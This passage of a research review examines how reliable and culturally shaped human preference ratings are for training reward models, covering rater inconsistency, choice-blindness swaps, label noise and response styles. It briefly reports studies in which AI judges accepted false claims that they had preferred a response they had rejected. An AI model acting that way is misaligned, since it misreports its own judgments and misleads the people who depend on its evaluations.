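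Ghafouri and colleagues add two other types. A measurement artifact comes from a problem with the task, such as a misread response or a confusing scale. A genuine preference reflects an attitude the person holds, though it may not be fully settled. They sorted the 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave clearly different scores to the same response from the same model.

| Type | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
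|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A response that only repeats the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a statement condemning people who lead insurrections | 63 and 85 |

The researchers couldn't observe what the raters were thinking, so they classified cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. It is therefore unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar phrases as non-attitudes. The scores of 10, 50 and 100 for one greeting could also reflect context, since the same reply might deserve 100 after a series of garbled ones and 50 beside a warmer one. Because the researchers selected these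 cases for their inconsistency, the 57% they called non-attitudes doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

The types still matter, because each calls for a different response from the developer. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, and would fix the form that produces artifacts. For constructed preferences, they would improve the question, but they accept that some instability is informative. If a rater would choose the plain-spoken advice in 75% of circumstances, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference.

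A consistent rater can still be answering a different question from the one the developer had in mind. If one rater always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "comforting", both will pass every repeat test, so repeats can't detect this failure of measurement invariance.

### Leaving out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters change the majority's verdict. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so they grouped its prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variance of scores within a theme by the variance within random groups of prompts scored by the same rater. They treated a low ratio as a sign of consistency.

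The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Keeping only their ratings changed the majority label between harmful and not harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Raters' gender, ethnicity, age, education and politics explained almost none of the variation in consistency, so a developer could not use these traits to select consistent raters.

But careful judgment can look like inconsistency on this measure. Suppose the privacy theme contains a harmless question about school records and a request for help with stalking. A rater who scores them 5 and 95 has a high variance, while one who scores both 90 looks consistent. This might also be why the "consistent" raters seemed stricter. Some labels would also change with any smaller group of raters. In simulations with five raters per prompt, the majority label changed for 17 prompts when the raters came from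 the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half.

Ghafouri and colleagues didn't retrain a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether doing so would help.

### Swapping the rater's choice

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with the rejected alternative. In a 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of faces, and the researchers secretly swapped some of the choices. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar test with 50 crowdworkers, who each made 20 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset. After each of four comparisons, Wu showed the worker the rejected response on the next page, described it as the worker's choice, and asked why it was better.

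The workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, and 39 workers missed all four of their swaps. One of them had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. After the swap, this worker praised the other response for its "specific and accurate information", although that response stated that Lucifer is a planet.

These results don't show that the original choices were wrong or arbitrary. The workers saw both responses when they chose, before the swap took place. The next page showed one response without its original label, so workers could notice the swap only if they remembered which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. They also had little reason to suspect the website. Nine workers who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire at the end.

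In 69 of the 200 cases (34.5%), the workers' explanations matched the response they had originally chosen, compared with 42 (21%) that matched the one substituted for it. Another 71 were too vague to match either. Showing the workers the same pairs again would have tested whether their choices were stable, but Wu leaves this to future work.

The experiment is better evidence against relying on explanations to catch mistakes. If software recorded the wrong choice, a rater who had to justify that choice would often defend it. Critiques that raters write after choosing may likewise describe the text in front of them rather than what led them to choose it.

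AI judges have a similar weakness. Wu told 15 language models that they had preferred a response they had actually rejected. Nine corrected the mistake almost every time when they could reread their own reasoning in the conversation. When the models had given only a verdict, without reasoning, some accepted the false claim much more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

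In a separate experiment, Wu deliberately reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the resulting 160,800 comparisons. Wu measured the reward margin, the average amount by which the preferred response outscored the other on unaltered test pairs. The smaller model's margin halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 33%. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed.

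The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern. If 90% of raters prefer A, the fitted reward difference is 2.20. Reversing 16% of the labels at random leaves A with about 77% of the votes (0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16), which reduces the difference to 1.22, a little over half the original. A keeps the higher reward unless half or more of the labels are reversed, so a test of accuracy shows no change at 16%.

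A reward model should be less confident when its data are less reliable, so a smaller margin isn't a fault in itself. It does weaken the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but developers can reduce the penalty to compensate. The stronger link between reward and length is more worrying. In the smaller model, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. It reached 0.39 with half reversed, when the labels contained no information about quality.

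Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. This raised a quality score by 0.335 with the original labels but gave no improvement with half the labels reversed, even though the reward model's own scores kept rising. The quality score came from a reward model trained on the original labels, so the test measures agreement with that model rather than with people. Wu didn't run full reinforcement learning.

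Mistakes on close pairs might do more damage than random ones. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model's preference changed in 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% when the reversed labels were chosen at random. But Wu reversed all of the close pairs, while raters who can't decide would reverse about half. That would leave no preference in the data instead of a false one, so the experiment probably overstates the harm.

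The 91% from the swap study doesn't measure how many labels are wrong in practice. The three-day repeat test is more relevant and implies an error rate of one in five. That rate isn't directly comparable with Wu's thresholds of 16% and 33%, because Anthropic's labels already contained errors before Wu reversed some of them. Software can also introduce many errors. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, and people discovered it only by inspecting the data months after release.

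### Fatigue and the rater's state

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists fatigue, boredom and an excess of choices among the threats to reliable feedback. Measurements of these effects come mostly from other kinds of labelling. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people as they labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. On average, they gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row at first, and between 1.7 and 1.9 times by the later batches. For two of them, runs of five or more identical labels became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. They may have been labelling with less thought, although a series of similar texts would also produce longer runs.

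A rater's standards can also shift from one day to another without any sign of tiredness. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled whether a turn of phrase in research papers was annoying. Among passages from 2026, one rater marked 5.6% as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch.

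If raters tire or change their standards independently, much of the effect averages out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider what would happen if many raters were under the same strain. Suppose a fifth of all judgments come from distressed raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a response that offers immediate emotional validation. An even split then becomes 53 to 47, however many raters take part. The fitted reward difference is only 0.12, but with a training penalty of strength β = 0.1, it multiplies the ideal trained model's odds of giving the validating response by 3.3.

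Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. In another of their examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same group. Together, these raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

These numbers are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the effect as a hypothesis. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation, where workers screen violent and abusive material. Public preference data rarely include raters' workloads, their breaks, or what they read earlier in the day, so outside researchers can't easily test the hypothesis.

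### Checks a project can afford

The most direct check is to repeat some of the items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that the rater doesn't just give the first answer from memory. In their example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 per judgment, and repeating 5% adds $250 to the $5,000 budget.

They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify only the most erratic raters. A rater who would repeat 70% of their choices in the long run could easily score from 50% to 90% on 20 repeats. The 500 repeats in the example would be enough to estimate the whole pool's consistency to within about four percentage points. Reversing the order of the two responses when a pair is shown again, as in the study of text similarity, also tests whether position affects the choice.

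Checking whether a rater's choices form a coherent ranking requires no repeat judgments, but it gives weaker evidence that the rater would choose the same way again. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), five people compared texts written to rebut a claim, and 83 to 89% of each person's choices fit the ranking implied by those choices. Each text appeared in only two or three of a person's comparisons on average, so even careless choices would often fit. The real choices were still significantly more coherent than randomly shuffled ones in 34 of 45 tests.

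Software can also record signs of hesitation while people read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters who agreed with each other reread the text more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more often. A project could use these records to decide which pairs to ask about again.

A "no preference" option lets raters avoid an arbitrary choice. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), people compared 120 pairs of answers and could declare a tie. Among the five raters the researchers kept, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice, so raters disagreed more often about whether a difference mattered than about which answer was better. When two raters both picked a side, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.68.

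The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss can't use ties, so developers often discard them, as Bansal and colleagues did. A tie may mean that both responses are equally good or that the rater can't judge them. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering "unsure" or "cannot judge" as an option, and point out that adding "I don't know" to surveys dramatically changes the distribution of answers. Neither study trained models with and without such an option, so its effect on the finished model is unknown.

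Some researchers use estimates of reliability in training. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* limited its training data to pairs that participants had marked "much better", because those choices were more stable. This left 291 of 673 clear preferences. Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate how reliable each rater is and give more weight to pairs on which raters agree. Their method outperformed several common ones on alignment benchmarks. But agreement with others is a poor measure of one person's consistency, because a rater who often disagrees with the rest may still give the same answer when a question is repeated.

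## How does culture enter the ratings?

Asking a rater the same question twice shows how much their answers vary by chance. It can't reveal the influence of culture, because someone who learned early on that it is rude to correct a superior in public will probably think so both times.

Culture can affect ratings through the choice of raters, the developer's instructions, the raters' values, their habits in using a scale, and the responses they are offered. Each needs a different remedy. For example, recruiting raters in more countries doesn't help if the instructions give them all the same definition of politeness. Raters also can't choose the answer they would prefer if it isn't among the responses, however good the instructions are.

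### Where raters live and which language they use

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces Community Alignment, a preference dataset from Meta, and compares it with PRISM and the dataset Anthropic published in 2022.

| | Anthropic, 2022 | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
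| Average comparisons per rater | 1,473 | 18 | 65 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | US and UK (473 people) | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India (2,215 people) |

PRISM's raters came from 75 countries, but nearly all of them worked in English. A Brazilian who chats with a model in English is probably younger, better educated and more familiar with American customs than most Brazilians. A dataset can therefore be less culturally diverse than its number of countries suggests.

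Cultural influence also depends on which tasks raters in each country do. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes one of NVIDIA's datasets, gives the locations of its raters for each type of task. India accounts for 19.9% of the coding category but only 2.8% of the general one. China accounts for 12.9% of the multilingual category and doesn't appear in the other three, while Canada accounts for 10.8% of the general category. Indian raters thus had far more influence over what counts as good code than over what counts as good general advice, such as what to tell someone whose manager has made a mistake.

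Commercial developers disclose much less. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reports that the makers of major models virtually stopped describing their raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. The paper bases this on *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of how developers build their models.

Academic datasets often omit information about who the raters are. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched for safety datasets that record both where raters come from and their age, gender or ethnicity. A keyword search alone turned up 1,062 candidates, but only eight datasets qualified. Recorded nationalities can also be misleading, because people with more than one may give whichever earns the highest pay on a crowdwork site. Saakyan and colleagues prefer to use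 the country where raters were born or have lived longest, and they recommend setting recruitment quotas by cultural background as well as by age, gender and ethnicity.

### Who defines "helpful"?

Developers tell raters what to look for. Suppose a company in California includes directness in its guideline for helpful responses. A rater in Manila might think it rude to correct a manager in front of colleagues, yet still choose the response that advises doing so because it fits the guideline better. The dataset then contains a judgment from the Philippines that reflects the company's norms. Hiring raters in 20 more countries wouldn't change this if they all followed the same guideline.

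Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) compare the word "alignment" to an empty signifier, a term to which different people give different meanings. Their framework covers which aspects of a model's behaviour matter, how to define them, and who defines them. Researchers often leave these questions open. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most don't define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in.

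OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave, but Lambert points out that outsiders don't know exactly how the document translates into data collection, so they can't check whether a model's behaviour matches what the raters were told. The AI Frontiers opinion piece *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* objects that a few people inside private companies decide what counts as aligned behaviour, and argues that societies where the models operate should have a continuing say.

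Developers have reasons to give every rater the same definition of "helpful". Without one, each rater may apply a different idea of the word, and the resulting disagreement is hard to interpret. Companies that score school essays train their raters on a shared rubric, and *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) cites research that found few large differences in strictness among such raters. However, when the same kind of training is used for politeness instead of essay coherence, it can suppress real differences in what raters consider polite.

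Nobody outside the companies can say how strong this effect is. To measure it, a developer could give raters in several countries the same pairs of responses under two sets of guidelines. If the raters' choices differed more between guidelines than between countries, the guidelines would matter more than where the raters were recruited.

### Differences in values between and within countries

Raters also disagree because they value different things. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis of two preference datasets, including HelpSteer2, in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Fewer than a quarter of these disagreements looked like plain errors.

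To find out how much of the disagreement between raters was related to culture, Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed the eight datasets they had found. They grouped raters using the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which is based on the World Values Survey and places countries along two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religious belief, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize individual autonomy. The map also groups countries with similar values and histories into zones, such as Latin America.

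The researchers used a statistical model that estimates how harmful each item is and how strict each rater is. They then measured how much of the variation in strictness the raters' cultural zones could explain, and did the same for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. The last column below shows the share of items they classified as culturally sensitive.

| Dataset and what people judged | Explained by cultural zone | Explained by demographics | Culturally sensitive items |
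|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM: chatbot conversations | 1.4% | 2.7% | Not calculated |
| DICES-990: chatbot conversations | 7.6% | 7.4% | 13.1% |
| D3: offensive comments | 5.2% | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| CREHate: toxic posts | 0.4% (not significant) | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| NLPositionality: hate speech | 1.7% (not significant) | 10.5% (not significant) | 11.1% (1 of 9) |
| Severity: harmful topics | 3.3% | 1.6% | 3.0% (2 of 66) |
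| DIVE: generated images | 2.6% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| CulturalFrames: stereotypes in images | 18.4% | 4.4% (not significant) | Not calculated |

Cultural zone explains 5.1% of the variation in strictness on average, about the same as demographics. Adding it to demographics improved predictions in six of the eight datasets. But the average falls to 3.2% without CulturalFrames, a dataset in which raters from each culture judged different images.

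By this measure, about 95% of the variation in strictness lies within cultural zones. The share within single countries must be somewhat lower, because countries in the same zone also differ, but Saakyan and colleagues don't report it. If two groups of equal size differ enough to explain 5% of the variation, a random member of the stricter group will be stricter than a random member of the other about 63% of the time. A rater's country is therefore a poor guide to their judgment. But in a dataset with thousands of raters, individual differences largely cancel out and the gap between groups remains.

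Average strictness also misses disagreement about particular items, because two groups can be equally strict overall and still object to different things. One comment in D3 began "Disgusting!" and attacked the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from countries with secular and self-expression values found it offensive, but all five from countries with traditional and self-expression values did.

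Saakyan and colleagues call an item culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one of the map's four quadrants would probably consider it unsafe. If a developer left out raters from that quadrant, the item would pass as safe. In most datasets, about 10% of items qualified when the researchers set the threshold on their probability score at 0.5. When they required more certainty and raised the threshold to 0.7, only about 3% did.

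Some items would also qualify by chance. The method accepts as few as three raters per quadrant. If an item has three raters in each of two quadrants, and every rater has the same one-in-three chance of objecting whatever their culture, the method would still classify the item as culturally sensitive about 19% of the time. The larger datasets average 26 to 52 raters per item, so chance should have less influence on their results.

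Language models can't yet replace the missing raters. When the researchers trained or prompted four models to predict each quadrant's verdict, the models did not consistently beat always answering "unsafe". A small fine-tuned model was somewhat useful for choosing which items to send to a more diverse group of people. It scored 0.72 on a measure of accuracy called F1, compared with about 0.67 for always answering "sensitive".

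Petrova and colleagues' HUMAINE project shows how much people can differ within countries. It recruited only in the United States and the United Kingdom, so it can't measure differences between Western and non-Western countries. They ranked its 28 models separately for each age, ethnic and political group. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed by 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. In the United States, for example, Magistral Medium came first among people aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it came second and tenth in the same age groups.

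Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small difference in preference could move a model several places in the ranking. Participants also chose their own topics, so older people may have asked about different things than younger people did. Still, the results agree with those of Ali and colleagues, who found differences between demographic groups but none between Germany and the United States.

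### Habits in using a rating scale

Two people with the same opinion may choose different numbers. Harzing (2022), in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, describes several habits, called response styles, that can produce this difference. They include favouring the ends of a scale (extreme responding), favouring its centre (middle responding), and a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content (acquiescence).

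In the example below, both raters think A is better than B and B is better than C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme rater | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Moderate rater | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 4.5 | 3 | 2 |

The moderate rater's scores no longer show that B is better than C, and they affect the averages less than the extreme rater's scores do. A's average is 2.5 points above C's, and the extreme rater contributes 2 of those points. If the extreme rater were instead joined by three moderate raters who held the opposite view and gave A, B and C scores of 3, 3 and 4, A's average would be 3.5 and C's would be 3.25, so one extreme rater would outweigh three moderate ones. With four such moderate raters, A and C would tie.

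These habits differ between countries. *The Relation Between Culture and Response Styles* (Johnson, Kulesa and colleagues, 2005) analysed about 18,000 questionnaires from employees in 19 countries, using the psychologist Geert Hofstede's scores for national culture. Extreme responding was more common in countries with high power distance, where people accept large inequalities of power, and in those with high "masculinity", Hofstede's term for an emphasis on personal achievement over relationships. Acquiescence was less common in individualistic countries.

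Harzing's 2006 study covered 26 countries. Respondents in Japan chose the middle of the scale most often and were the least inclined to agree. Those in China and Hong Kong also favoured the middle and avoided the ends, while those in India and Malaysia did nearly the reverse. People in Southern Europe and most of Latin America agreed more readily than those in Northern and Western Europe. National averages hid some differences within countries. In Malaysia, ethnic Chinese respondents generally fell between Malays and respondents in China.

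The two studies partly conflict. Harzing found more acquiescence in countries with high power distance and in countries with high uncertainty avoidance, where people are uncomfortable with ambiguity. Johnson and colleagues found less acquiescence in both. They counted how often people agreed with two opposing statements, which separates the habit of agreeing from sincere agreement. However, Smith, Vignoles and colleagues note in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* that Johnson and colleagues measured acquiescence in only ten countries.

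In a study of 55 cultural groups in 33 countries, Smith and colleagues also found that the form of the question changes which cultures acquiesce most. When people rated their agreement with statements, acquiescence was strongest in cultures that value harmony and similarity to others. When people instead judged how much a described person resembled them, it was strongest in cultures that value self-reliance. A developer therefore can't use a country's acquiescence score from a survey to correct ratings of chatbot responses.

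Raters' working conditions may strengthen some of these habits. *Response Styles in Survey Research*, by Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, reviews studies showing that people answering in a second language use the middle of the scale more and the ends less. Two other studies in the review link acquiescence to mental effort. Both conditions apply to someone in Nairobi or Manila who reads long English responses for hours, although neither finding comes from studies of people rating model responses.

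### Comparisons and preference strengths

Asking raters to rank responses avoids much of the problem. A moderate rater who gives two responses the same score can still say which is better. In a 2009 study by Harzing and 26 collaborators, lengthening the scale from five points to seven reduced middle and extreme responding but did little to reduce national differences in how readily people agree or disagree. Ranking removed all of these response styles, because everyone who ranks the same number of options has to use each position once.

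In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had fifteen experts on Chinese painting, five for each type of painting, rate works from 1 to 5 and compare them in pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than from ratings (0.697). The advantage remained when the researchers equalized the number of judgments. The researchers then used paintings that the experts rated alike as fixed points to convert the comparisons back to a 1-to-5 scale. All the experts judged Chinese art, so the study can't show whether comparisons also remove differences between cultures.

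Recording how strongly raters prefer an answer brings response styles back into the data. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a private question to the manager over plain speaking and habitually mark it "slightly better", while 40% prefer plain speaking and habitually mark it "much better". A loss that ignores strength favours the private question by a reward difference of 0.41. A loss that weights "slightly better" by 1 and "much better" by 3 gives the majority a total weight of 0.6 and the minority 1.2, so it favours plain speaking by 0.69. If the two groups come from cultures with different response styles but care equally about the answer, the developer has trained the model to follow the minority because its members habitually choose the stronger rating.

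A "no preference" option can have a similar effect. Petrova and colleagues found that participants aged 55 and over declared a tie for the overall winner in 12.5% of comparisons, compared with 9.7% for those aged 18 to 34. If the developer discards ties, people who declare them more often have less influence.

### Making ratings comparable

Ratings from two groups are comparable only if the question and the scale work the same way in both, a condition called measurement invariance. It requires that two people who see a response the same way be equally likely to give it a 4, whichever group they belong to. If Japanese raters give a response 3.2 on average and Indian raters give it 4.1, the gap shows a difference in opinion only when this condition holds.

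Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a statistical model that separates a rater's severity from the thing being rated. Adapted to model responses, it gives the odds of choosing one level over the level below it:

ln(P(k) / P(k−1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold(k)

Each response has a quality, each criterion a difficulty, each rater a severity, and each step between adjacent levels a threshold. Suppose the quality is 2, the difficulty is 0, and the threshold between ratings of 3 and 4 is 1. A rater with a severity of 0 is 2.7 times as likely to choose 4 as 3, while a rater with a severity of 1 is equally likely to choose either.

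Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish let the thresholds vary between raters as well, so their model can also represent a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale, which the ordered-logit model of Afsharrad and colleagues cannot.

A simpler remedy is within-rater standardisation, which subtracts a rater's average from each of their scores and divides by the standard deviation. The extreme rater's 5, 3 and 1 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and the moderate rater's 4, 3 and 3 become 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. The two raters now carry similar weight, but the moderate rater's preference for B over C is still missing.

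Standardisation can also remove real opinions. If people in one country find nearly all of a chatbot's responses too blunt and rate them low, subtracting their average removes the complaint. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) standardised each participant's 36 ratings, so it drew conclusions only about differences in the pattern of ratings, not in their overall level. Standardisation also needs enough ratings from each person, because someone who happened to see only five responses, all of them bad, would look like a harsh rater.

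If everyone in one group scores everything a point lower, a rating model can't separate higher standards from a habit of using lower numbers based on the data alone. Saakyan and colleagues' measure of strictness may therefore combine values with response style. In D3, for example, 289 of the 485 culturally sensitive items were unsafe only to raters from countries with traditional and survival values. Those raters may have objected to more of the content, or they may have chosen higher harm ratings in general.

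Response styles can also distort measurements of how well a model matches a group's values. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) tests this with an imaginary model that gives the middle answer to every question in a European survey. Although this model has no opinions, it appears closer to the values of groups that favour the middle of the scale. The World Values Survey doesn't correct for response styles either, as Smith and colleagues point out, so the cultural map may have been affected too.

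### Response styles in preference data

Few researchers have measured response styles in the data used to develop language models. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish did so with 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected on news summaries during early work on RLHF. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Three of them were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

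Correcting for these habits changed the ranking of the systems that had written the summaries. Among the trained models, T5 had the highest raw average. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. However, the researchers fitted the statistical model separately for each system, so the corrected ranking depends on whether the separate scales are comparable. Some estimates are also based on few ratings.

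That study compares individuals, not cultures. No published study appears to have measured whether response styles differ by culture in preference data for language models. The survey research makes it likely that they do, but the size of the effect is unknown.

To show how culture affects ratings, a dataset should have people in several countries grade the same responses on the same scale. The best-known public datasets don't do this. PRISM has a fine scale and raters from many countries, but each person rated their own conversations, so a low score could come from a harsh rater or a bad response. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, but they only picked a favourite and gave no grades.

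### When the preferred answer isn't on offer

Raters can choose only among the responses they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would like the chatbot to mention their faith, while others would prefer a secular answer. If every response is secular, a rater who wanted a mention of faith still has to choose one, perhaps for its warmth or clarity, and the data don't record that preference.

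Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, each with four responses. One was an ordinary response from Llama 3.3. The researchers prepared the other three, one for each end of a scale of values and one balanced between them. For most prompts, the scale was one of the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. Each participant saw 20 prompts in a local language and chose a favourite response to each.

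In all five countries, most people's average choices were near the balanced position, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four quadrants. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models, whose average scores in English fell almost entirely in the quadrant for secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both axes as the lowest-scoring models. The models leaned the same way, though less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

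The other 59% don't necessarily reject what the models write. Each participant saw about 14 prompts across the two axes, or seven per axis if they were evenly divided. With seven prompts, someone who chose at random among the three prepared responses would average near the balanced position, with a typical deviation of about 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale, so some of the spread is noise. The main analysis also excluded every case where a participant picked the ordinary Llama response, which removes some of the people who were satisfied with it. The gap between people and models is still wide, but its size depends on these choices.

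Developers usually generate the responses for a comparison independently, so the responses tend to express the same values. Zhang and colleagues found that only 15% of sets of four responses included at least one with traditional values, and 30% included at least one with survival values. Making the models' choice of words more random didn't reliably help, because a differently worded answer can express the same values.

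Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely in the same set. They ask one model to write four responses at once that represent "diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional response to 60% and the share with a survival response to 53%. If each response were independent and equally likely to be traditional, it would take about 23 responses instead of four to reach 60%.

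The researchers then tested whether models could learn different values from such data. They paired PRISM's opening prompts with three kinds of response sets: independent responses from Llama, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated responses from Llama alone. GPT-4o chose the response in each set that best matched a particular value, such as traditional or secular. The researchers trained two Llama models on these choices with several methods, including DPO, and GPT-4o judged whether the trained models expressed the value more than the original models did.

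The fine-tuned models won close to half the time with either kind of independent response, as they would by chance, and about 70 to 90% of the time with negatively correlated responses. Responses from one model with the new instruction therefore worked much better than those from 21 models without it. This supports the claim that the usual response sets contain too little variety to teach these values. But GPT-4o made the choices and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would learn from the less consistent choices of real people.

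Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment. For the first message in each conversation, raters chose among three negatively correlated responses and one ordinary Llama response. They explained 44% of their choices in writing, which can help researchers tell whether someone chose a response for its values or its style.

The instruction doesn't specify which values to include, so the values raters see depend on what the model produces when asked for diverse responses. Nearly half the sets still had no response expressing survival values. Differences outside the two axes, such as whether to correct a manager in public or in private, may be missing more often, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test for them.

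## What happens when differing judgments become one reward?

A preference dataset can include raters from many cultures and responses that express many values, but training usually reduces the raters' judgments of each response to one reward. The rule for merging those judgments, called aggregation, determines how much a minority's opinion affects the finished model. Developers have often treated disagreement as noise that averaging will remove, which is reasonable only if most disagreements are mistakes.

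### Why raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two public datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. In MultiPref, four raters compared the responses directly, and in HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5. They left out pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference. Raters still favoured different responses in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's.

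The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a disagreement can have several causes.

| Class | What the raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
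| Style | Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Whether the model is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken text | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement. In one case, raters split over a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Most of the disagreements weren't simple mistakes. But the researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters, and agreed only moderately with each other about which causes applied. None of the categories concerns politeness or religion. A dispute over whether to correct a manager in public would probably be classed as style, and the table wouldn't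 show whether the two sides came from different cultures.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained reward models to see whether the rewards reflected these disagreements. They merged each HelpSteer2 response's ratings into one and trained one model to predict the merged rating. When raters had agreed on the better response, the model's predictions for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average. When some raters had significantly preferred one response and some the other, the predictions still differed by 1.34 points.

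The researchers then used the size of the reward difference to pick out contested pairs, assuming that a smaller difference meant more disagreement. On their measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Every model with a single reward scored between 0.40 and 0.49, including models trained on every individual judgment. A single reward can't distinguish a pair that everyone finds equally good from a pair where half the raters love one response and half love the other, because both can produce equal rewards.

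AI judges also tend to favor one response even when people disagree about which is better. One judge picked a winner in 76% of the MultiPref pairs that raters disagreed on most, and in 73% of the pairs they agreed on. The researchers also found 21 prompts in an existing benchmark where people would probably disagree about whether a chatbot should comply or refuse. The benchmark's AI judge preferred the complying response every time.

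### From votes to a reward

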